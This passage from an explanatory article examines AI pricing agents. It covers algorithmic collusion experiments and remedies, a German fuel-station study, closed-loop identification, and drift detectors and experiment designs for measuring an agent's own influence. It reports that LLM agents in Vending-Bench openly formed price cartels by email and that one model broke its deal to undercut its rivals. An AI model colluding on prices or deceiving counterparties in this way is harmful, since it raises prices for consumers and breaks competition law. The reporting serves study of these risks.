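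The agents' written notes changed in a similar way. When agents saw full histories with the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed strategy toward the rival, such as setting a high price for it to follow or avoiding a price war. When they saw summaries with the rival's prices hidden, 3–6% of their notes did. An agent that can't see its rival's prices has little basis for working out how its own prices affect them.

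Hiding prices doesn't reliably keep them low, however. When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of agents, they saw a pattern they call *anchor-and-harvest*, in which one agent holds its price high, or keeps returning to a high price, and the other charges slightly less and takes the customers. In one run, costs were 0.10 and customers would pay up to 0.36. After about 45 periods, an agent that set single prices held its price at 0.36. The other agent, which chose probabilities every period, matched that price two thirds of the time, sharing the customers, and went one step lower the rest of the time, taking them all. This gave it two thirds of the profit.

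When that agent could no longer see its rival's price, it could still tell from its own sales that high prices worked. Prices rose and fell in cycles, and the average dropped from about 0.36 to 0.26. The agent with less information still earned 71% of the profit. Each of these results comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often they would recur.

In another single run, a language model led a simple pricing program to raise its price. The program went up one step after any sale and down one step after any period without sales. From the third period, the language model matched the program's price exactly. The two then shared the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21. The same approach failed against a learning algorithm that used its rival's prices to calculate what it would have earned at every possible price.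 This algorithm stayed just below the language model's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model gave up its high price.

### Three ways to bring prices down

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits when prices stayed above the Nash price. The third added another seller that set random prices around the old Nash price. The table gives average prices on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the joint monopoly price.

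| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The third seller had the strongest effect, but it also made the market more competitive. The Nash price fell from 1.47 to about 1.38, so the last row uses a new scale. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, much further than the Nash price did. The experiment can't separate the effect of ordinary competition from that of a seller that doesn't follow the others. Garra cautions that prices below the Nash price may be a sign of too much competitive pressure.

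The agents were never told about the damages and saw only their reduced profits. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognized the rule. The agents changed their prices in response to a cost they were causing, apparently without identifying it. These results are preliminary because they come from a single model, with only seven runs for each remedy and prompt.

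### Agreements made by email

In all of these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, agents can also email each other. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to end up with as much money as possible. Agents have used email to agree openly on prices, which is illegal for competing businesses in many countries.

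Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to coordinate prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations.

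A July match shows how weak such an agreement can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed to sell a bottled drink that cost each of them $1.50. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its competitors' customers. Unlike the rivals in Calvano's experiment, Sol's competitors had no established habit of punishing price cuts.

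TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure matches the model's average from running a machine without competitors. We can't tell from one match whether the one-cent cut decided the result, since the agents also had to buy stock, negotiate with suppliers and deal with customers.

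### Fuel stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. It examines German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations have to report their price changes, but nobody had published a list of which ones used the software. The researchers therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to competitors. If at least two of these shifted at about the same time, they inferred that the station had adopted the software.

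Stations might adopt software because their local market is already changing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, because decisions at a brand's headquarters should depend less on conditions in any one local market.

Margins rose at stations that adopted the pricing software if they had competitors, but not if they had none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. In a 2020 working-paper version, the estimated increase was about 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if it had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay.

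Simulations can't establish that real margins rose, because real companies have managers, legal risks and customers who can drive elsewhere. But in a simulation, researchers know costs and demand, so they can calculate the Nash price. They can also force a price cut, or restart the market from the same moment with one sentence changed. Assad and colleagues could do none of this, and couldn't inspect the software or even confirm which stations used it.

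So we can't determine from the German data whether the software had learned to retaliate. The working paper found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption and interpreted the delay as a sign of learning. But even with ten price changes a day, a year has only 3,650 periods, far too few for a Q-learner like Calvano's to learn from scratch. The software may have learned faster or trained in simulations first. Or the stations' prices may have risen together while each program ignored its rivals, as described in the previous section.

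## When data can separate the agent's effect from outside change

Researchers studying German fuel stations couldn't see which ones used pricing software. An agent has a complete record of its own actions, but even that may not be enough to work out their effect. If the agent always responds to the same observation in the same way, it can be impossible to separate its effect from outside change, however long the record.

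### A tie that more data can't break

Suppose the desk agent tries to keep the cost of a click near $1.50. Let y(t) be the number of cents by which the cost exceeds $1.50 in week t, and u(t) the number of cents by which the agent's bid exceeds its usual level. The next week's excess is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise.

Here a is the share of an excess that would remain after a week if the agent kept its usual bid, and b is the number of cents that each extra cent of bid adds to the next week's cost. The agent always lowers its bid by 40% of the excess, so u(t) = −0.4y(t). Substituting this gives

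y(t+1) = (a − 0.4b)·y(t) + noise.

The agent can therefore learn a − 0.4b from its records, but not a or b separately. The combination is 0.7 if a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and also if a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. In the first market, an excess of 50 cents would shrink to 45 cents by itself, and the agent's lower bid takes off another 10. In the second, it would shrink to 40 cents, and the lower bid takes off another 5. The agent sees 35 cents on average in both markets, though its influence is twice as large in the first. The records fit a = 0.7 and b = 0 equally well, in which case the agent's bids have no effect.

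The difference matters when the agent considers a different bidding rule. If it stopped adjusting its bids, an excess would halve in about seven weeks in the first market and three in the second. To remove the excess in one week, it would have to cut its bid by 1.8 times the excess in the first market and 3.2 times in the second. If it made the larger cut in the first market, a cost that was 50 cents too high would be 35 cents too low a week later.

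Engineers call this arrangement a *closed loop*, because the system's output determines its next input. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions for learning a system's parameters when the controller follows a fixed linear rule without random variation, as the agent does here. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) reports that some common methods fail on closed-loop data, but that choosing the model that best predicts the next observation still gives correct estimates in several cases. The problem in the example is that the bid is always an exact multiple of the cost.

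### What breaks the tie

The agent can add a random amount w(t) to each bid. The next week's excess is then (a − 0.4b)·y(t) + b·w(t) + noise. Since chance picked w(t), it is unrelated to anything else in the market, and the agent can estimate b by comparing what happens after high and low values of w. After n weeks, the standard error of this estimate is about

(standard deviation of the noise) / (standard deviation of w × √n).

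If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cents and the random changes have a standard deviation of 5 cents, the agent needs 400 weeks to reduce the standard error to 0.1, which is enough to tell 0.5 from 0.25 fairly reliably. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 20 cents, it needs only 25 weeks.

Changing the rule also works. Suppose the agent starts cutting its bid by 80% of the excess instead of 40%. It can now learn a − 0.8b as well, which is 0.5 in the first market and 0.6 in the second. But this assumes the market stayed the same when the rule changed. If the agent is in the second market and a happens to fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the same week, it will find 0.5 and conclude that its influence is twice what it is. Switching between the two rules several times, at random moments, makes such a coincidence less likely.

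A delay can help if the agent knows about it. Suppose the agent gets its cost figures a week late, so that u(t) = −0.4y(t−1). Then

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − 0.4b·y(t−1) + noise,

and the agent can estimate a and b separately, because they now apply to different weeks. It has to know that the market itself has no two-week memory. If costs from two weeks ago also had a direct effect c, the agent would learn only c − 0.4b, and the tie would be back. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) gives the general version of this condition, which is that the feedback rule must be of sufficiently high order. Roughly, the rule has to draw on more of the past than the system does.

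Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) proved in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification* that feedback can even make an experiment more accurate when the output's variation is limited. Suppose the shop's owner won't accept click costs with a standard deviation above 25 cents. Within this limit, an agent in the first market that makes only random changes to its usual bid can give those changes a standard deviation of about 9 cents. If it also follows its 40% rule, which cancels some of the ordinary swings, it can raise the standard deviation of its random changes to about 30 cents. It then needs about a twelfth as many weeks to estimate b equally well.

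### Learning that stops too early

The bidding agent followed one rule throughout. A pricing agent that refits its demand model every week keeps changing its price at first, but the price can settle before the agent has learned how customers respond. Researchers call this *incomplete learning*.

In the first desk example, the shop sells 10 − 1.4p desks a week at a price of p hundred dollars, and the best price is $357. If the agent charges $400, it sells 4.4 desks a week on average. The false line 8.8 − 1.1p also predicts 4.4 sales at $400, and under that line $400 is the best price. An agent that believes this line will stay at $400, where its average sales will keep matching the line. A false line like this exists for every other price too.

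Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, studied sellers who always charge the price that looks best so far. They proved that such a seller may never settle on the best price, even if demand never changes. The proof covers only cases in which the price gets stuck at the highest level allowed, which may be rare. But their simulations suggest that the price can also get stuck between the lowest and highest levels allowed, and that it practically never settles on the best one.

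Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, found that changes in the market often don't get an agent learning again once it has stopped. In their example, the average response is θ times the agent's action. The true θ is 2.5, and the agent sets its action to one less than its estimate of θ. If the estimate falls to 1, the agent does nothing and observes only noise. Similarly, an agent that decides its usual price is best offers no discounts, and so learns nothing more about them.

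In 20% of 2,000 runs, the estimate got stuck at 1. It still got stuck in 20% of runs when θ slowly rose and fell between 2.5 and 4.5, and in about 45% when θ followed a random walk. More than 96% of runs kept track of θ only when it moved steadily away from 1. So outside change does not reliably replace variation in the agent's own actions. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that an agent can get unstuck without deliberate experiments by fitting its model to a suitably chosen window of recent data. Estimates from a short record are noisier, so they move the agent's action away from zero more often.

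An agent that buys ads may never learn that bidding pays if it doesn't bid. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulated an online florist that gets some free clicks and can bid for more, but learns how paid clicks respond only when it bids. If the florist starts out 98% sure that bidding doesn't pay and always acts on its best estimate, it never bids and gives up more than half of the revenue it could earn each season.

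Mohammadi tested *posterior sampling* as a remedy. The agent draws one possible market at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts as if that market were real. A florist that draws once a season has a 2% chance of trying a bid each season, so it waits 50 seasons on average. If it draws again in every period of the season, the average wait is about three seasons.

### How much to experiment

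Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, worked out how much a pricing agent needs to experiment. They compared the agent's revenue over T periods with that of a seller who knows the demand curve. An agent that never experiments can lose revenue in proportion to T, and so can one that experiments at a constant rate forever. In the worst case, every method loses at least an amount proportional to √T, because the agent learns more from prices further from the usual one but also loses more revenue by charging them.

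The desk agent can come close to this minimum by keeping the price in week t at least κ/t^{1/4} away from the average of all past prices, where κ is a constant. If κ is $40, the required distance is $20 in week 16 and $10 in week 256. When the average past price is already the best price, these departures cost the agent $22 in the first week, $5.60 in week 16 and about $416 over 100 weeks. Constant departures of $40 would cost it $2,240 over the same 100 weeks. Den Boer and Zwart's similar method bars prices in a slowly shrinking interval around the past average.

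These results concern long-run growth, so a small shop may still learn slowly. If weekly sales vary by about two desks for other reasons, then after 100 weeks of the shrinking departures the standard error of the estimated slope would still be about 1.2, compared with a slope of 1.4.

Prior knowledge greatly reduces the revenue lost while learning. If the shop has charged $400 for years, it knows almost exactly how many desks it sells at that price and has to learn only the slope of demand. It can learn about the slope from sales at any other price, including the best one, so it no longer has to choose between earning and learning. Keskin and Zeevi show that the loss can then grow as slowly as log T, rather than √T. Over 10,000 periods, √T is 100 and log T is about 9. But a seller who never experiments can still return to $400 and get stuck there.

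### Learning from past forecasts

Forecasts can create the same tie as bids. Suppose the desk agent uses office size to forecast each lead's chance of buying, and follows up more often with leads that have higher forecasts. Large offices buy more, but the agent can't tell how much of this is due to their size and how much to the follow-ups.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an agent can learn the effect of its forecasts from past records. It assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not which cases arrive. The agent fits a second model, which predicts the outcome from both the features x and the forecast ŷ the agent gave at the time. If outcomes are αx + βŷ and the forecast was always ξx, the records determine only α + βξ, so the agent can't separate α from β. As with bids, randomness in the forecasts makes it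 possible to separate the two effects, but only for forecasts that similar cases sometimes received.

The shape of the forecasting rule can help even without randomness. If the direct effect of office size is linear but the forecast was curved, the agent can attribute the curved part of the outcomes to the forecast. A threshold can help in a similar way. Suppose the agent calls every lead whose score is at least 20%. Leads with scores of 19% and 21% are nearly alike, so if 15% of the first group buy and 24% of the second do, the calls probably explain most of the difference. To estimate the effect of calls on leads with scores of 60%, the agent would have to assume it is the same as near the threshold.

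Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census records with simulated forecast effects. Adding the old forecasts as an input made predictions under a new forecaster worse when none of the conditions held, but the model with that input generalized to the new forecaster when any one of them did. This approach requires the agent to save its forecasts along with the outcomes. The researchers also advise changing a forecasting rule gradually, because conclusions about very different rules depend more on the assumptions.

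### When both kinds of shift happen at once

Lee and Zrnic model data that come partly from customers who respond to the agent and partly from an outside source that changes over time:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t.

Here D(θ) is the response to model θ, P_t is the outside distribution in round t, and α_t is the outside share. The best model and the stable model can now both change from round to round.

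Suppose the outside share is one half in the first desk example, so that the demand level is z = 0.5(10 − 0.4p) + 0.5m, where m is an outside level that the agent can't affect. When m is 10, the stable price is $455. In a slow season, m falls to 8 and the stable price falls to $409. An agent that retrains on its latest sales changes its price from $455 to $405, then $410, then $409, but this retraining doesn't identify why demand fell.

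In the earlier theory, retraining converged if ε < γ/β, where ε is the strength of the response, γ the curvature of the loss and β its sensitivity to the data. Lee and Zrnic's condition is weaker:

ε < γ / ((1 − α_min)β),

where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round. In the second desk example, ε was 2.5 and the limit was 2, so the price swung more and more widely. If half the data came from outside, the limit would be 4 and retraining would settle.

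They also limit the *stability regret*, which is the total extra loss compared with using the stable model of each round. For retraining, it is at most

L/(1 − k) · (‖θ₁ − θ₁^PS‖ + Σ_t ‖θ_t^PS − θ_{t+1}^PS‖), with k = (1 − α_min)εβ/γ,

where θ_t^PS is the stable model in round t and L limits how fast the risk changes with the model. The sum is the *path length*, the total distance that the stable model moves. If it moves only now and then, the average loss per round becomes small. If it jumps by a similar amount every week, the bound grows in proportion to time and guarantees little.

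A simulation with credit records from 30,000 people fits this theory. When the outside part changed at random in every round, retraining did better if the outside share faded quickly. A larger outside share helped retraining when the outside part stayed fixed, because more of the data stayed the same.

To get close to the best model rather than the stable one, Lee and Zrnic compare two slightly different models, as Chen and Huang did with policies, but use both in the same round. For instance, they could show half of the visitors a higher price and half a lower one. Both groups visit in the same season, so the season can't explain a difference between them. If the performative risk is convex, the total excess loss over the best model of each round grows at most like d√T · (1 + path length), where d is the number of parameters and the path is now that of the best model. With only one model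 per round, the factor d√T becomes √d · T^{3/4}.

The desk agent could not rely on such a split, though, because demand depends on the shop's reputation for being expensive, which is the same for both halves of the visitors. Comparing the halves would show how a visitor responds to a price but miss the slower effect on who visits.

### Does the agent need to know the cause?

It seems natural that an agent has to know whether it caused a shift before it can respond well. The argument for this view can be set out in four steps:

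1. The agent should pick the action with the best results after everyone has responded to it.
2. To do so, it has to know how the responses to different actions would differ.
3. Records made under one fixed rule can't tell it this.
4. So it has to find out which past changes it caused.

The first step doesn't apply to every task. An agent that forecasts next week's click costs for a budget only needs to be accurate under the policy it is already following. Retraining can keep it accurate through a slow season without knowing the cause, as long as the environment doesn't respond too strongly to the agent and outside conditions don't fluctuate sharply. But this accuracy doesn't carry over to a new policy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if forecasts have a linear effect on outcomes, a model that ignores this effect loses accuracy when the forecaster changes. For squared errors, the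 added loss is the square of the effect's strength times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts.

Some goals also let an agent choose well without knowing how responses differ. Suppose the shop's workshop makes exactly five desks a week, and the agent wants a price that sells five. If it charges $357, expects five sales and gets five on average, the price is right even if the agent is wrong about the slope. Den Boer and Zwart distinguish hitting a known target like this from maximizing revenue. An agent that wants the most revenue can't check its price this way, because it doesn't know how much it could have earned.

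An agent that follows a fixed rule can sometimes separate its own effect from outside change, although it can't in the bidding example. A known delay, a threshold or a curved forecasting rule can make this possible. In each case, the agent has to assume something about the market that the same records may not let it check.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion goes too far. To choose a price, the agent has to know how sales would respond to it, which is a different question from why sales fell last month. An agent that tries two prices side by side can learn which one earns more without learning why sales fell. Knowing the cause of a past change also may not tell the agent what to do next. The agent could have known for certain that its discount led the rival to cut its price a week early, and still not known whether the rival would raise its price again if the discount ended.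 Knowing the cause is useful when it helps the agent predict what an action will do, such as whether resting a list of leads will revive it.

Learning the response can also cost more than it is worth. A paper in *Econometrica* (1988) proves that an agent that weighs current reward against the value of information is sometimes better off never learning the truth. In the slow season above, the best price of $375 would earn the shop only $14 a week more than the stable price of $409, so a few months of price tests could easily cost more than the shop would gain before the season ended. In the second desk example, customers respond much more strongly and the best price earns $220 a week more than the stable one, so even an expensive test would soon pay for itself.

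## Tests that detect a self-caused shift

Software that monitors a model often includes a *drift detector*, which raises an alarm when new data stop resembling old data. In the desk agent's bad week, a drift detector would have raised the same alarm when the reply rate fell from 6% to 3%, whether the cause was too many emails or a holiday.

Some drift detectors track the mix of incoming cases, such as the share of leads that are law firms, and others track a model's errors. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that a change in the incoming cases doesn't always make a model much worse, so an alarm from the first kind may not require action. An error-based detector can miss a problem like the agent's self-fulfilling forecast about law firms, which looked accurate every week.

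The pattern of a change can narrow down what changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts drift by the part of the system that changes, and shows in simulated data that different kinds leave different traces. For example, a change in how outcomes arise can make a model less accurate while the incoming cases look the same. The desk agent could conclude from such traces that its leads have become less willing to reply. But a third email and a holiday both have that effect, so this conclusion wouldn't tell the agent whether it caused the shift.

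To tell these apart, a test has to vary the agent's actions independently of everything else in the market.

### The checkerboard detector

Gower-Winter and colleagues proposed the first detector of this kind in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It looks for feedback that changes which cases arrive. Suppose the desk agent marks some enquiries as priority and answers them within an hour. If small offices get priority, they may recommend the shop to other small offices, which then write in too. A simplified version of the detector would work as follows:

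1. For 1,000 enquiries, the agent gives priority to small offices and not to large ones, whatever its own model recommends. For the next 1,000 it does the opposite, and it keeps swapping. On a chart with office size on one axis and time on the other, the pattern looks like a checkerboard.
2. Within each block of 1,000, the agent compares the first 100 enquiries with the last 100. If small offices sent 40 of the first 100 and 48 of the last 100, their share rose by 8 points.
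3. The agent collects these changes in two sets, one for blocks in which small offices had priority and one for blocks in which they didn't. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

If many small companies open in the spring, their share will tend to rise in both kinds of block, so the comparison largely removes this outside trend.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, split into 100 blocks, and repeated each setting 50 times. Each case comes from one of several clusters, and a cluster's weight determines how often it produces cases. The weights start at random values between 0 and 1. Whenever a prediction triggers the feedback, the cluster's weight changes by σ. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm in two sets of runs.

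| Strength of feedback (σ) | Feedback makes both classes rarer | Feedback makes one class more common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector nearly always found strong feedback, but it raised no more alarms for the weakest feedback than for none. The researchers set the test to have a false alarm rate of 1%, but across all their experiments it raised alarms in 0% to 20% of the runs without feedback. They consider this rate low, but it would matter to an agent that ran the test often. If 10 of the agent's 100 campaigns caused strong feedback, a test with 94% detection and 10% false alarms would give it about nine correct alarms and nine false ones.

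Longer blocks improve detection because the feedback has more time to build up. But detection fell sharply in runs where sudden outside changes came more often than once per block. A gradual outside change can also cause detection errors if it moves cases from one group to the other within a block. For example, a hiring boom could turn many small offices into large ones.

The detector also needs enough cases of each class. Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated feedback to real records of drinking water, loans and credit card payments. Detection was nearly perfect for water and loans, except when the feedback was weakest. It never worked for card payments, because only 0.172% of the records belonged to the rarer class, so about 84% of windows of 100 cases contain none. Desk sales are also rare. If 4% of visitors buy, a window of 100 contains about four buyers, and one more or fewer changes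 the count by a quarter.

### A settled market hides the agent's influence

In another experiment, the detector shared the stream with an ordinary classifier that caused feedback of its own. The detector found the feedback in every run when it handled all the cases. The detection rate fell to 58% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. The classifier had quickly pushed the stream to a stable state, leaving little further change to detect.

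An agent may have a large influence on its environment even if the detector raises no alarm. For example, after a shop's agent has given priority to small offices for a year, most of its enquiries may come from them, week after week. The mix of enquiries isn't changing, but it is self-caused because it would be different under another policy. To detect this, the agent would have to withdraw the priority for long enough that small offices stopped recommending the shop.

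The same experiments included two standard drift detectors. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and raises an alarm when the averages of the older and newer parts differ clearly. DDM raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* lists both as methods that track errors, but Gower-Winter and colleagues class ADWIN as one that tracks features. When paired with the classifier that caused feedback, ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than the checkerboard detector. DDM never detected it, because the feedback made classification easier and the classifier's errors didn't rise. However, ADWIN also reacts to outside changes, and its alarms don't distinguish them from feedback.

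An agent should also avoid retraining during a test, because a new model causes a different shift. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, simulated ten rounds of feedback on credit records. Retraining the model after every round moved the data about 18% further from its starting point than keeping the model fixed did, and made the results vary much more between runs.

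### Random forecasts before launch

The checkerboard detector tests whether forecasts change who arrives. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) presents OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection), a method for testing whether forecasts change what people do after they arrive. OPAB can run before anyone deploys a model.

Suppose the desk agent plans to forecast which leads will buy and to follow up only with those it marks as likely. Before it has a model, it flips a coin to mark each lead as likely or unlikely, and follows up only with those marked likely. It then counts how many leads in each group buy. Because the marks were random, a large difference between the groups means that the forecasts affect sales.

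Let α₀ and α₁ be the shares of leads that buy after a forecast of "unlikely" and "likely", and let s = α₀ + α₁. With N leads in each group, the counts to expect on average give a chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far two groups differ, of

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [s(2 − s)].

At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if this statistic exceeds 3.841. Setting it equal to 3.841 and solving for N gives Gower-Winter and Krempl's estimate of the number of leads needed in each group:

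N = 3.841 · s(2 − s) / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

If follow-ups raise the share of buyers from 4% to 8%, then s = 0.12 and N is about 270. If they raise it only from 4% to 5%, N is about 3,300.

These numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula puts the expected result at the threshold, so chance will push the actual result below it about half the time. To detect the effect 80% of the time, a common standard, the agent needs roughly twice as many leads, or about 550 per group for the larger effect and 6,700 per group for the smaller one. The smaller effect would therefore take about 13,400 leads across both groups, more than the 10,000 on the agent's list.

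Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the available sample. They argue that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if a company can't run a large enough test and has no other way to detect such effects.

OPAB can also miss a large effect. Suppose follow-ups raise sales to small offices from 4% to 6% but annoy large offices, whose rate falls from 6% to 4%. If the list has equal numbers of each, 5% of leads buy in both test groups and the test finds no effect. OPAB can therefore show that forecasts affect outcomes but can't rule out an effect. It also has to wait for outcomes, so if offices take two months to choose a desk, the test lasts at least that long.

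Gower-Winter and Krempl ran a test on real data from the Open Bandits dataset, which comes from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. For some visitors, the site had placed recommended items at random and recorded their clicks. The researchers treated placement on the left or right as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87).

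The effect on men's clicks was tiny. OPAB detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000. Clicks were also rare. When the researchers threw out enough records without clicks to balance the two outcomes, detection in samples of 1,000 rose from 5% to 23%. But a balanced sample of 1,000 contains 500 clicks, and collecting those takes far more than 1,000 visits. Balancing therefore leaves fewer records to analyze but doesn't reduce the number of people who have to take part.

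### When the test groups share a market

Comparing random groups is misleading if the treatment of one group affects the other. Suppose the shop sells 200 desks a month, the most its workshop can make, with 100 going to each of two groups of offices. The agent starts following up with the first group, which now buys 110 desks and leaves 90 for the other. The test shows a gain of 22%, but the shop still sells 200 desks.

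Statisticians call this *interference*. It is common in online marketplaces because buyers have limited budgets and sellers have limited stock. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, give the example of an advertiser that already spends its full $100 budget. A better way of choosing viewers can't make it spend more. But if the platform tries the new method on half of its members, the advertiser will spend more of its $100 on that half, and the method will seem to raise revenue.

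One remedy is a *switchback* test, which treats everyone in a market alike at any given time and switches the whole market between treatments at random. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. Drivers and riders in a city all affect one another, so the company changes fares for the whole city at once. Switchback tests suit a price that every customer can see.

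A switchback can still give a wrong result if the effects of one period carry over into the next. Switching less often reduces this error, as *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes, but it also leaves fewer periods to compare. Some changes are also unsuitable for switching. Lyft couldn't use switchbacks to test a new driver feature, according to *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021), because the app would have kept changing between two very different designs and the company wanted to measure long-term effects.

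For a small seller, the main problem is how long a test takes. In the first desk example, the shop sells about 4.2 desks a week at the stable price of $417 and 5 at the best price of $357. If weekly sales vary by about two desks for other reasons, the agent needs about 89 weeks at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With prices of $317 and $517, it needs only eight weeks at each, but the shop would earn about $140 a week less than at $417. The test would cost roughly $2,200, and the shop would need another 45 weeks at the better price to earn that back. Even these estimates assume that the shop's reputation adjusts immediately.

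Another remedy is a *cluster* test, which puts people who affect one another into the same group. The desk agent could assign offers to whole offices instead of individual leads, so that colleagues don't compare different offers. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) tested a pricing change at Airbnb both on individual listings and on clusters of similar listings, and found evidence that interference had biased the test on individual listings. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains that both clusters and switchbacks make estimates noisier because they reduce the number of separate units. If 2,000 leads work at 400 offices and colleagues always decide alike, the test has only 400 independent results.

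### Splitting the budget

Liu and colleagues developed a *budget-split* test at LinkedIn. The platform randomly divides its members into two halves and splits each advertiser's budget equally between them. The software that controls an advertiser's spending treats the halves as separate campaigns, so neither half can take money from the other. The platform makes the change being tested in only one half. The method assumes that a market half the size behaves like the full one, which is reasonable with millions of members.

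Liu and colleagues compared the designs in two LinkedIn marketplaces, using an effect size that a budget-split test would detect 80% of the time. A switchback test would detect the same effect about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance at a 5% threshold. A test that assigned whole ad campaigns to groups would detect it 5% of the time in one marketplace and 12% in the other. Budget-split tests also detected harmful changes, worth millions of dollars in annual revenue, that campaign-level tests had missed. The researchers found "one to two times overestimation of the treatment effect" in ordinary tests on individual members.

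Each additional test requires dividing the budgets again, so companies can run only a few at a time. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) proposes running tests in parallel in separate parts of the market to get around this limit.

The desk agent can split its own budget but not its rivals' budgets. If it tests two bids, it can give each bid half of the money and half of the cities where it advertises, so that the higher bid can't use up the other's money. But a rival that advertises in every city still has a single budget. If the higher bid drains that budget in Boston, clicks may become cheaper in Chicago, where the agent is testing the lower bid. The higher bid would then look worse than it is.

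### Keeping some people out for good

Many effects appear only after months, when most tests have ended. To detect them, the agent can keep a *permanent holdout*, a small random group that never receives the treatment. For example, it could send most leads an email every week but limit 500 randomly chosen leads to one a month. In the first month, it might get 40 replies per 1,000 leads from the main group and 30 from the holdout, so a one-month test would favor weekly emails. By the sixth month, after some people have tired of the emails and unsubscribed, it might get 18 from the main group and 25 from the holdout.

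A holdout misses effects that everyone shares, as does a price test that splits visitors into two groups. If the weekly emails ruin the shop's reputation with mail providers, the monthly emails will go to spam too, and the gap between the groups will understate the damage.

### Measuring how much influence a company has

Tests like these can also measure how strongly a company affects people in general. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define *performative power* as the largest average change that a company could cause in a group of people:

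P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the group of people, and F is the set of actions the company could take. Person u's data are z(u) under current conditions and z_f(u) if the company takes action f. The function dist measures the difference between z(u) and z_f(u), E is the average over random variation, and sup gives the largest effect of any action in F. The result depends on which people, actions and data the investigator chooses.

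An investigator doesn't have to try every action, because the effect of any one of them is a lower bound on performative power (P). A randomized test may understate that effect because it compares totals. Suppose an email persuades 30 of 1,000 leads to buy a desk and puts off 20 others who would have bought one. The test shows a gain of 1%, but the email changed what 5% of the leads did, and performative power counts all 50.

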